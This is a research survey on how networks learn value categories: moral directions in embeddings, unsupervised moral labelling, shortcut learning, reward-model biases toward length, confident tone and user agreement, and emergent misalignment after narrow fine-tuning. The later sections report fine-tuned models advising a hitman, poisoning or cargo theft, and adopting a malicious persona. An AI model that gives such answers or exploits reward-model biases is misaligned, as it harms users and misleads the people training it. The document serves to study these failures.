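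Similar results come from other collections of word vectors. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) used GloVe, an older set of vectors, to estimate people's ratings of words. The estimates correlated with the ratings at 0.73 for how pleasant a word is, 0.67 for how much control it suggests, and 0.58 for how exciting it is. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) found that the direction from negative to positive was largely shared across English, Polish and French, most clearly between English and Polish.

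Whether good-versus-bad is the dominant direction depends on what researchers measure. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) warns that the main direction in its own word list follows pleasantness partly because psychologists chose those words to cover the full range of pleasantness. The same caution applies to the 28 scales, many of which, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, are already evaluative. Good-versus-bad is the main thing those scales have in common, but the analysis didn't cover everything else that the models' word vectors encode, and good-versus-bad may be a much smaller part of that whole.

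A general direction for good and bad makes a rough evaluation easy to learn. But it combines beauty, health and kindness, which value-laden categories often require us to separate. For example, a network that used unpleasantness in place of cruelty would classify a spinal tap as cruel.

### Kinds of good that models confuse

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models separate moral goodness from good grammar and high price. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In a second set, they added irrelevant objects at four price levels. For instance, someone donates a kidney to a stranger and notices either a $25 or a $7,500 watch on the nurse's wrist.

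People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, but the correlation for the model Qwen2.5 7B was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of a correct sentence about paying for clean water at 9.29. Its ratings of economic value and morality had a correlation of 0.73. Most of the open models' ratings mixed up morality and grammar, while the closed models' ratings did not. Ratings that mixed up morality and economic value also appeared in closed models, including GPT-5.4 nano.

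The moral ratings had a correlation above 0.9 with people's ratings and hardly changed with grammar or price, so a test of moral judgement alone would have missed the problem. Cho and colleagues suspect that this closeness between kinds of good also helps explain why training a model on one kind of bad act can change its behaviour in general.

They then intervened on the directions. Ordinary ablation had no reliable effect, so they subtracted each direction twice, which reverses its contribution:

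x → x − 2(w · x)w

where w has length 1. Reversing the moral direction in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B lowered its correlation with human moral ratings from 0.92 to 0.68. The same intervention raised the correlation of its economic ratings with real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, didn't change. This is good evidence that the model uses the moral direction, both where it should and where it shouldn't.

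The economic direction predicted the prices of a separate set of objects with a correlation of 0.77, but reversing it left the model's economic ratings unchanged. Cho and colleagues think those ratings were probably too poor to get much worse. Another possible explanation is that the model doesn't use this direction when it rates prices, since a direction can predict prices without the model using it.

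### Moral labels without human supervision

Another approach is to let the model label moral cases itself and compare the labels with people's. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method for this called Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM. It searches for a set of labels D with a high score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label given all the other examples with their labels. If the labels follow a concept that the model already has, each label is easy to predict from the rest. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. This term helps rule out trivial solutions, such as giving every example the same label. α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

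The search typically begins with about eight examples labelled at random. At each step the program picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search continues.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applied ICM to four base models, which have only been through pretraining. The first dataset was 2,024 everyday judgements sampled from the Commonsense Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM's labels matched people's at least 81 percent of the time with every model. When asked directly, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B did only slightly better than chance, and the 70-billion-weight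 version reached about 75 percent. ICM also did better than the chat versions of the same models, even when the chat versions were given many worked examples.

The second dataset, ETHICS, covers several kinds of moral question. On commonsense cases, accuracy rose from 65 to 86 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 67 to 96 percent in Mistral-7B. On questions of duty and justice, it rose from about 58 to 80 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Utilitarian questions ask which of two outcomes is more pleasant. These remained difficult, with accuracy rising only from 52 to 60 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 76 to 82 percent in the 70-billion-parameter version. Models fine-tuned on human labels were more accurate than ICM's raw labels on this dataset, but fine-tuning on ICM's labels closed most of the gap.

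The third dataset combines 38 human rights with 213 social groups, and a model makes an error if it fails to affirm that a group has a right. Base models made errors in 11.97 percent of cases and chat models in 9.85 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for ICM.

These results are strong evidence that pretraining gives models much of what they need to reproduce common moral judgements. ICM was given no human verdicts, so the labelling scheme it found must have come largely from the base model. However, people did supply the concept to apply, by ending each commonsense case with the claim "What I did was clearly wrong".

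The method also depends on how salient a concept is to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The instructions were only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. ICM might also fail to recover an unusual moral standard, because the labels that fit together best for the model would follow a more common one.

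Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that most methods of this type pick out the most salient feature, even when the prompt asks for another. When asked to sort political statements by factual correctness, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The methods were also about as confident about contested political claims as about solutions to maths problems. Canavan and colleagues didn't test ICM, but a related method that needs less compute failed in their tests. This is a reason to check whether ICM's labels would still track the moral feature when a more salient one is present.

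### Do networks group things as people do?

A network could agree with people about many individual cases and still organise them differently. *Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (2025) compared more than 200 trained vision networks with macaque monkeys, American children and adults, and adults from the Tsimane, an indigenous people of Bolivia. All did matching tasks, in which they chose the best match for an item. The three tasks concerned similarity of appearance and meaning, the regularity of shapes, and relations between items.

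As the tasks became more abstract, both the networks' and the monkeys' choices became less like those of adult humans. Larger networks sometimes did better on shapes and relations, but greater size could make their grouping by meaning less human-like. The networks' internal representations still shared some structure with those of every human group, so similar representations evidently don't guarantee similar choices. None of the tasks involved values, and these networks learn mainly from images, so the results provide little direct evidence about how a language model classifies harm. They are still a reason to test abstract categories separately instead of assuming that success with concrete ones will carry over.

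*Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) compared small language models with brain scans of people judging moral scenarios. Fine-tuning the models on moral judgements, the scans or both did not significantly improve how well their activations predicted brain activity. Predictions were also no better for regions linked to moral reasoning than for visual regions, which served as a control. The result shows that a model can get better at classifying moral cases without becoming measurably more brain-like, but with such small models and so little scan data, it doesn't rule out a resemblance.

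### Clear cases and the boundary

The accuracy figures for ETHICS come from a dataset that excludes ambiguous items, for example by requiring four out of five raters to agree. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the cases that would show where a category's boundary lies. If 90 of 100 cases are clear and 10 are borderline, a model that gets every clear case right and guesses on the rest will score about 95 percent with the borderline cases included and 100 percent without them.

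People and models can agree on a verdict for different reasons, even in fairly clear cases. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 items based on ETHICS to seven models and a pool of five people. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict 88 to 89 percent of the time. For commonsense cases judged wrong, people and models also chose the moral principles involved, such as harm, honesty or justice. The researchers measured the overlap between two raters by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number that either chose. The average overlap was 0.35 between a person and a model, 0.42 between two people, and 0.69 between two of the leading models. People disagree with one another so much about principles that their overlap with models is only modestly lower. But the leading models resemble one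 another much more than people do, so they may also make the same mistakes on new cases. A model's stated reasons also may not be what produced its verdict.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, kept the cases on which people disagree. They collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from an online forum, along with 51,776 verdicts on whether the person had acted acceptably. Because the forum may have been in the models' pretraining data, they had the dilemmas rewritten and removed any that a model could still trace to the forum. They then asked each model for a verdict as many times as there were human verdicts.

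The models' verdicts were close to people's when nearly all people agreed. In the most evenly divided dilemmas, the proportion of "acceptable" verdicts from the GPT models differed from the human proportion by an average of about 34 percentage points. The models often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable". They also drew on fewer values in their explanations. Their ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 percent for people's ten most common values.

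Part of this gap may come from how the researchers asked. A model that always gives the same verdict may still be able to predict that people are divided, and asking it to estimate the split would test that directly. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which studied choices between patients who need a transplant, notes a similar criticism, that it is unfair to compare repeated answers from one model with answers from many people. Its results follow the same pattern, in that models often matched the majority in clear cases but diverged sharply from people when the trade-offs were contested, and usually recommended one patient even where people remained divided. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions brought the models' choices closer to people's and made them express indecision more often, though not reliably in the cases where people were undecided.

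## When examples fit both a value and a surface feature, which is learned?

Examples that illustrate a value always have other features too. If the considerate answers in a training set are also the polite ones, the rules "approve considerate answers" and "approve polite answers" fit the set equally well. Politeness is then a surface feature, an easily detected property that accompanies the intended category without defining it. A model that learns the politeness rule will approve a polite reply that ignores the user's distress. Language models probably have internal features for both properties, so we can't tell which rule a model would learn by finding a feature for the value inside it.

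### The cost of a rule in bits

Suppose one person has to tell another the labels of some examples that both can see, using as few bits as possible. She can state a rule and then add whatever is needed to correct the rule's mistakes. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that neural networks choose between rules roughly as she would. The total cost of using a rule p is

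J(p) = L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to state the rule. In the sum, p(y | x) is the probability the rule assigns to the correct label y for example x, so a confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the sum and a confident mistake adds a lot. This is called a two-part code, and the simplicity bias of networks corresponds to the L(p) term.

Suppose the politeness rule takes 20 bits to state and is right 90 percent of the time, while the consideration rule takes 200 bits and is always right. With the politeness rule, each label it predicts correctly takes 0.15 bits to encode and each one it gets wrong takes 3.32 bits, an average of about 0.47 bits per label. The consideration rule needs no bits beyond the initial 200. A learner could also list the labels without any rule, using one bit for each.

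| Number of examples | Bits to list the labels | Bits with the politeness rule | Bits with the consideration rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 29 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 | 67 | 200 |
| 384 | 384 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 489 | 200 |

With fewer than 38 examples, memorising the labels takes the fewest bits. The politeness rule then takes the fewest until about 384 examples, when recording its mistakes takes as many bits as the 180 extra needed to state the consideration rule. If the politeness rule were right 99 percent of the time, the consideration rule would take fewer bits only after about 2,200 examples. If politeness and consideration always went together in the data, the politeness rule would take 20 bits for any number of examples, and the consideration rule would always take more.

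Pretraining can shorten a rule, as Marty and colleagues also point out. If it cut the consideration rule to 50 bits, the switch would come after 64 examples instead of 384. An evaluative concept can even be the shorter of the two rules, and then a preference for short rules favours it from the start.

### Birds, digits and a coin

Image recognition has long had this problem. Water birds usually appear in front of water, so a network trained to separate them from land birds can do well by using the background. It then fails on a duck in a field. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reviewed many such cases under the name "shortcut learning".

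Marty and colleagues tested their account by training a network to sort pictures of handwritten digits into those below 5 and those of 5 or more. The digit's shape always gave the right answer. They also coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the answer in 75 percent of the pictures. To estimate the length of each rule, they shuffled the other features so that only one was informative, then measured how many extra bits a network needed while learning to use it. By this measure, a rule is short if networks learn it from few examples.

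They then trained new networks on sets of different sizes and shuffled one feature at a time to see which one the networks relied on. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape, at about the size the calculation predicted. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks switched gradually, though, whereas the idealised learner switches all at once.

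More data didn't always help. In another version, the shape indicated the right answer only 85 percent of the time. A faint pattern at the edge of the picture, combined with the colour, indicated it every time, but networks had to memorise 100 different designs to use the pattern. They relied on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but not when trained on a lot. This resembles Wentworth's worry that a capable learner would model the raters.

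The networks were small and the pictures simple. Marty and colleagues also estimated the lengths from how fast the same kind of network learns each feature, so the agreement is less surprising than it would be with an independent measure of length. Their result supports the calculation as a description of when networks switch, but we can't use it to work out the length of a rule for consideration in a language model.

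A similar failure occurs in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. It still played skilfully but was pursuing something other than the coin, a failure the researchers called goal misgeneralisation. More practice on the original levels would not have helped, because "get the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward on all of them.

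### The Deep Value Benchmark

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable test on language models, using recognisable human values. Each prompt describes several choices that one user made between two AI assistants. The user always picks the assistant with a certain value and a certain surface feature. In one example about legal work, the user chooses an assistant that avoids harm and gives frequent updates rather than one that corrects past errors and gives few.

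The researchers then swap the surface features and have the model predict the user's next choice. One assistant avoids harm but gives few updates, and the other corrects past errors and gives frequent updates. The model counts as following the value if it predicts that the user will pick the harm-avoiding assistant, and as following the surface feature if it predicts the other choice.

Six of the values are duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, including honesty, justice and not harming others. The other five, including tradition and security, come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. For the surface features, GPT-4o generated pairs of opposites such as formal and informal address. Ashkinaze and colleagues kept 20 pairs based on how shallow, neutral and widely applicable people rated them. People correctly told the values from these 20 pairs 91 percent of the time, not counting neutral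 ratings.

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta with 5, 20 or 40 example choices in the prompt, and collected 104,725 usable predictions. The models followed the value 30 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The rate ranged from 23 percent for GPT-4.1 mini to 40 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Additional examples made almost no difference. The rate was 31 percent with the fewest examples and 30 percent with 20 or 40. We would expect this from the two-part code, since no example separated the value from the surface feature. Larger models didn't do better either. In three of five comparisons within a model family, the smaller model followed the value more often.

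Tradition and universalism were partial exceptions. Models followed tradition 51 percent of the time and universalism (here, concern for everyone's welfare, not only the user's) 42 percent of the time. Models were more likely to follow a value if they rated it as uncommon and distinct from other values. Respect for religion or traditional culture may stand out in a description of office software as much as a surface feature does.

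In follow-up tests on a smaller sample, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models write a short rationale before predicting. This lowered the rate at which the models followed the value rather than the surface feature from 30 to 25 percent, and the rationales often mentioned the surface features. Telling the models to rely on the user's underlying values rather than shallow preferences raised the rate from 30 to only 33 percent.

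### Is following the surface feature a mistake?

A low score on this benchmark isn't clearly an error. *From Weights to Words* (2026) notes that when two options differ in many ways, a choice between them doesn't reveal which difference mattered. Someone choosing legal software may well care more about how often it interrupts them than about whether it puts avoiding harm ahead of correcting errors. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value isn't always the more reasonable basis for a prediction, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rate.

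Only models took the main test, so there is no human score to compare with theirs. People did take some other checks, but the researchers told them which values were involved. When people knew that a user put one value above another, they predicted the matching choice in 91 percent of trials, and language models did so in 95 percent. The models could therefore apply a value when told what it was. In the main test, they either failed to work out the value from the examples or gave it less weight than the surface feature.

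The rate stayed far below 50 percent even with the explicit instruction, which should have removed any doubt about what the researchers wanted. But the models still had to decide which feature was the underlying value, and the wording of the options sometimes made this unclear. In the legal example, one option describes frequent updates as transparency that "may help anticipate and prevent any potential issues". A reader could reasonably conclude that this user wants frequent updates because they prevent harm. The error-correcting assistant in the test question looks for "potential communication errors", which also sounds like preventing harm.

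The benchmark is a deliberate worst case, because the value and the surface feature go together in every example. Real data usually contain some exceptions. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and far more capable ones have since replaced them, so the 30 percent figure may not describe current models. Because the examples appear only in the prompt, the test measures preferences the models already had from earlier training. It doesn't show what they would learn if they were trained on the examples.

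### A charter or the cheapest crew

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, did change the weights. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that is loosely based on egalitarian principles and never mentions cost. The charter gives each voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest, then to the one with the most recorded deferrals, and finally to the one with the lower registry number.

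The researchers fine-tuned models on 8,192 examples where both methods pick the same crew, then tested them on cases where the methods disagree. In a second version, they replaced 164 of the examples (2 percent) with cases where only the charter gives the right answer. The table covers models that had never read about the charter, so they could learn it only from these examples. The percentages don't add up to 100 because models sometimes chose another crew or gave an unreadable answer.

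| Model | No separating examples: charter / cheapest | 2 percent separating examples: charter / cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% / 69% | 65% / 28% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% / 47% | 85% / 11% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 37% / 55% | 77% / 9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 20% / 71% | 43% / 50% |

Without separating examples, the models mostly chose the cheapest crew, although the two larger Gemma 3 and GLM models split fairly evenly. Adding separating examples reversed the preference in three of the four models, while the smallest, with 4 billion weights, hardly changed. Each figure comes from a single training run. An earlier GLM run with a different training recipe favoured the charter by 53 to 40 percent without separating examples.

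The two-part code helps explain why so few examples can matter. If the labels were simply yes or no, encoding them with a rule that was right 98 percent of the time would take about 0.14 bits per label, or roughly 1,160 bits over 8,192 examples. A learner that minimised the combined length of the rule and the encoded labels would switch to any perfect rule that was less than 1,160 bits longer. The charter fits on half a page, and much of it consists of comparing numbers that the prompt supplies.

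For the same reason, the experiment is only indirect evidence about values. Anyone can apply the charter without knowing what people care about, so it isn't a value-laden category like "harm". "Cheapest" is also a motive in its own right, and pretraining may already have inclined models towards it. The experiment does test whether networks prefer an easy rule to a more complicated one that fits equally well, and how much evidence it takes to change that preference.

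### What the model read beforehand

Earlier training can also determine whether a model learns the value or the surface feature. Baines and colleagues trained some models on many documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, in a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning called midtraining. After fine-tuning on the same ambiguous examples, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90 percent of the conflicts with this midtraining and 37 percent without it.

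Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found a similar effect with cheese preferences. Their fine-tuning examples showed preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, that could reflect valuing affordable things, favouring American things, or just a taste in cheese. One model was first trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by attachment to America. After identical fine-tuning, the first model preferred affordable items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

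In the two-part code, the documents shorten the description of one of the rules. But their influence was fragile in the charter experiment. When 2 percent of the fine-tuning examples favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, GLM-4.5-Air's share of charter choices fell from 90 to 13 percent. In conversation, its answers still showed knowledge of the charter and favoured following rules over maximising profit about as often as those of the version that followed the charter, so an interview would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

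The training method also mattered. When Baines and colleagues trained models on the ambiguous cases with reinforcement learning instead of worked examples, a Gemma 4 model given documents about the charter followed it only 8 percentage points more often than one without them, and both usually chose the cheapest crew. When allowed to reason before answering, the model often considered the charter, sometimes quoting phrases from the documents, but still picked the cheapest crew.

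### Reward models that learn length and tone

Developers face this problem whenever they train a model on human preferences. They commonly collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, a network that scores new answers. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. If the reward model has learned a surface feature, the language model learns to produce answers with that feature.

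Many such features correlate with people's choices between answers. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the answers people choose are disproportionately long, and agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) identifies other features that models can exploit, including paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and words repeated from the question. Length is a particularly difficult case because it often accompanies quality, since a fuller answer may be more helpful.

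In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used school maths problems to separate length from correctness. For each problem they produced a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171) and a padded version of the correct answer (477). A reward model that responded only to correctness would score both correct versions above the wrong answer equally often.

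None of the five reward models tested consistently preferred the correct answer regardless of length. The oldest did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually preferred the correct answer when it was padded. A test in which the correct answer was always padded would have made this model look good at maths. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had chosen the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

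All five reward models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. When both answers were wrong, they scored the one stated flatly above the one that began by admitting doubt. Adding such an admission to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. People value honesty about uncertainty, so here the preference for a confident tone works against a value.

Another test, RM-Bench, also sets style against quality, and *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models score close to chance on its hardest part. The tests can also contain shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches a dataset for surface features that predict the labels. In one section of RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models, length and formatting features dominated its results, so a reward model could earn some of its score there without judging quality. In another section,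 on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features held up as a predictor of the labels.

### Removing a surface feature

Fein and colleagues tried to correct reward models after training. They found the direction in a model's activations that separates padded answers from concise ones, then removed it. This reduced the length bias, and the same method reduced biases related to expressions of uncertainty and answer order. It didn't significantly lower accuracy on a general test. But it was much less effective against the tendency to reward agreement with the user or preferences for the writing style of particular language models. Those biases don't seem to lie along a single direction.

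Correcting one bias can also strengthen others. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when a reward model relies on several related surface features that each carry some information about quality, suppressing one increases its reliance on the rest. The paper cites earlier work by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of reducing the influence of length also lowered overall accuracy. The failure rate more than doubled on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

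Another approach is to change the training examples. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses ties, pairs of answers that are equally good, to reduce a model's reliance on surface features. If the two answers in a tie differ only in length, a model that rewards length will wrongly score the longer one higher, and training will correct it. Adding more ordinary preference data may not have this effect, because longer answers will still be preferred more often. *Selective Tie Learning* picks the ties expected to reduce the reliance most, so that a limited number has more effect. Someone still has to suspect a surface feature before they can write pairs that vary it, which is easier for length than for a feature nobody has noticed.

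## Why does training on one kind of bad act change a model's conduct in general?

After fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, some language models also behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a training set of insecure programs fits two rules equally well, "write insecure code", which is defined by topic, and "do harm", which is defined by a value judgement. The affected models generalise at least partly along evaluative lines. Results from the Deep Value Benchmark seem to conflict with this, since models there mostly followed a surface feature instead of a value, but the benchmark's examples never changed the models' weights.

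### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer was code with a security flaw and no comment about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in more than 80 percent of new tasks. The researchers also asked it eight questions unrelated to programming. Another model rated how harmful the answers were, and about 20 percent counted as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. When a user complained of boredom, the model suggested looking for expired medicines that could make the user woozy. It advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50 percent.

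Models trained on secure code didn't behave this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. The two insecure-code datasets differed only in the code's apparent purpose, so Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the apparent intent behind the answers. The effect also appeared in a base model, so it can't be just a side effect of safety training.

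The training examples don't need to contain a harmful act. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, then left that instruction out of the training data. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Models trained on these sequences also gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training data.

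### Training a model to be bad at one thing

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) used the effect to study inductive bias. They noted that experts surveyed in advance had failed to predict it. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned replies to about 40 percent of general ones.

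Researchers first tried to limit the model's bad behavior to medical advice by adding good advice on other subjects to the training data. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. With twelve good examples for each bad one, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model also gave almost no bad medical advice.

A penalty on changes elsewhere worked better. Training then minimised

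L(medical) + λ · KL(other topics)

L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns the training answers low probability. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's next-token predictions have moved from the original model's. The researchers calculated it on advice about other topics, such as finance. λ sets the strength of the KL penalty, and the best narrow model needed a λ of a million in one set-up.

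| Training data and method | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned replies to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
| One part bad medical advice to 12 parts good advice on other topics | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with a penalty on changes elsewhere | Up to 65% | 0% |

The model was therefore able to learn the narrow rule, but ordinary training led to the general one. Some models trained with a weaker penalty appeared to have learned only the narrow rule, but they had learned the general one in a suppressed form. They gave misaligned replies to general questions only after the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights.

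### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and colleagues then compared the narrow and general solutions. In these tests, fine-tuning left the original weights unchanged and learned a small set of additional numbers at one layer. The norm of these numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares, measures the size of the change they make.

A solution is efficient if it reaches a low loss with a small norm. To measure this, the researchers scaled each solution to a range of norms and calculated its loss on the medical examples at each one. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's lowest loss.

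A solution is stable if noise does little damage to it. The researchers replaced the learned numbers x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

where y is random noise at right angles to x, and ε sets the amount of noise. As ε increased, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution than for the general one.

The narrow solution's higher loss isn't surprising in itself, because adding a second requirement to training usually makes the first harder to meet. But when the researchers removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the model drifted to the general solution instead of improving on the narrow one, and became broadly misaligned.

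In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the size of the training steps over time to look for a solution that fit the narrow data equally well but caused less harm elsewhere. They found no large improvement, though they may not have reached really different solutions.

### The cost of a condition

One explanation is that the narrow rule needs an extra condition. "If the question is medical, give bad advice" is longer than "give bad advice". Every training example is medical, so in the two-part code the condition adds length without saving any bits on the labels.

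This explains why a learner would prefer the general rule, but not why the general rule fits the medical examples better. It may fit better because a narrow model, which gives bad answers only to medical questions, sometimes fails to recognise a question as medical. Suppose a general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 90 percent, for a loss of 0.15 bits per example. A narrow model gives it 99 percent when it recognises the question as medical, but 1 percent in the one case in twenty where it doesn't. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at about 94 percent, but so is its average loss, at 0.35 bits, because it loses 6.6 bits on each question it fails to recognise.

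Critics reply that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and that a model in doubt could treat the question as medical, which wouldn't lead it to recommend a hitman. Defenders answer that small doubts are enough to put a narrow model at a disadvantage, because a question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, and a narrow model has to hedge where a general one doesn't. If the defenders are right, a narrow model should be less confident in its bad advice when a question is less clearly medical, which researchers could test.

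Neither version explains why "be bad" is available as a single rule. A model might have stored careless medicine, violence and political extremism separately, in which case learning one would leave the others unchanged. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution also influences the model's predictions of pretraining text more than the narrow one does. This suggests that the model had already learned a broad distinction between good and bad because it helps predict what people write.

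### What kind of character would do this?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an account of where the distinction comes from. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Examples of bad behaviour would then be evidence about which character is speaking. Bayes' rule describes the inference:

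P(character | examples) ∝ P(examples | character) × P(character)

A generally malicious programmer and one who is malicious only in code are equally likely to write insecure programs, so which character a model learns from those programs depends on how common each was in its pretraining text. Owain Evans, who supervised Betley and colleagues' research, gives this explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). An assistant that sabotages Python code but is ethical about everything else would have a very odd personality, and pretraining text would contain few examples of it.

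*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) supports this account with evidence from inside the models. It reports an internal feature for a toxic persona that grows stronger during training on insecure code and then becomes active on unrelated questions. One of the models wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

Evans also describes an experiment with no bad acts in the training data. His team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite composer, which together fit only Adolf Hitler. The researchers had kept politics out of the examples, but the model began to call itself Hitler and express his political aims. Models can therefore infer a whole character from scattered clues. That makes the explanation plausible for insecure code, though the clues there are much less specific.

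*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on an evil character's answers caused much stronger misalignment than fine-tuning it on incorrect advice, and did less damage to its general abilities. But an evil character's answers already display malice, so the model had less to infer from them.

If the explanation is right, a model learns the link between bad acts from its pretraining text. Changing what that text says about AI doesn't seem to break the link. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models whose pretraining data differed in this respect. All four, including the one pretrained on extra material about well-behaved AI, became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets. This may be because models learn what bad characters are like mostly from writing about people.

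### Does the whole character change?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to questions that were less like their training examples. They took 822 questions that people had put to chatbots and measured how far the original model's representation of each one lay from the average of the training examples. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers averaged −0.73. When the researchers instead told the original models to be evil, there was no consistent relationship. They therefore doubt that fine-tuning replaces the assistant with a villain, since a villain should behave badly whatever the question.

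Writing the examples as code instead of advice, with the same content, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 percent.

Soligo and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets share one internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues found that this holds for only some datasets. In the model Olmo, the direction for bad medical advice was similar to the one for bad financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77) but unrelated to the one for insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on bad medical advice lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3 percent.

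These results rule out a single switch that makes every answer equally bad, but not a malicious character that some questions bring out more than others. Evans's team produced a clear case by fine-tuning a model on recipes that were normal except that those with seafood contained something poisonous. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Because the other recipes were normal, the model learned to link bad conduct to the topic, though that conduct still spread from poison to theft.

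### How common is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, were significantly more misaligned both times. In five of the seven affected training runs, the models learned most of the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping early could avoid the misalignment and still keep at least 90 percent of the coding skill.

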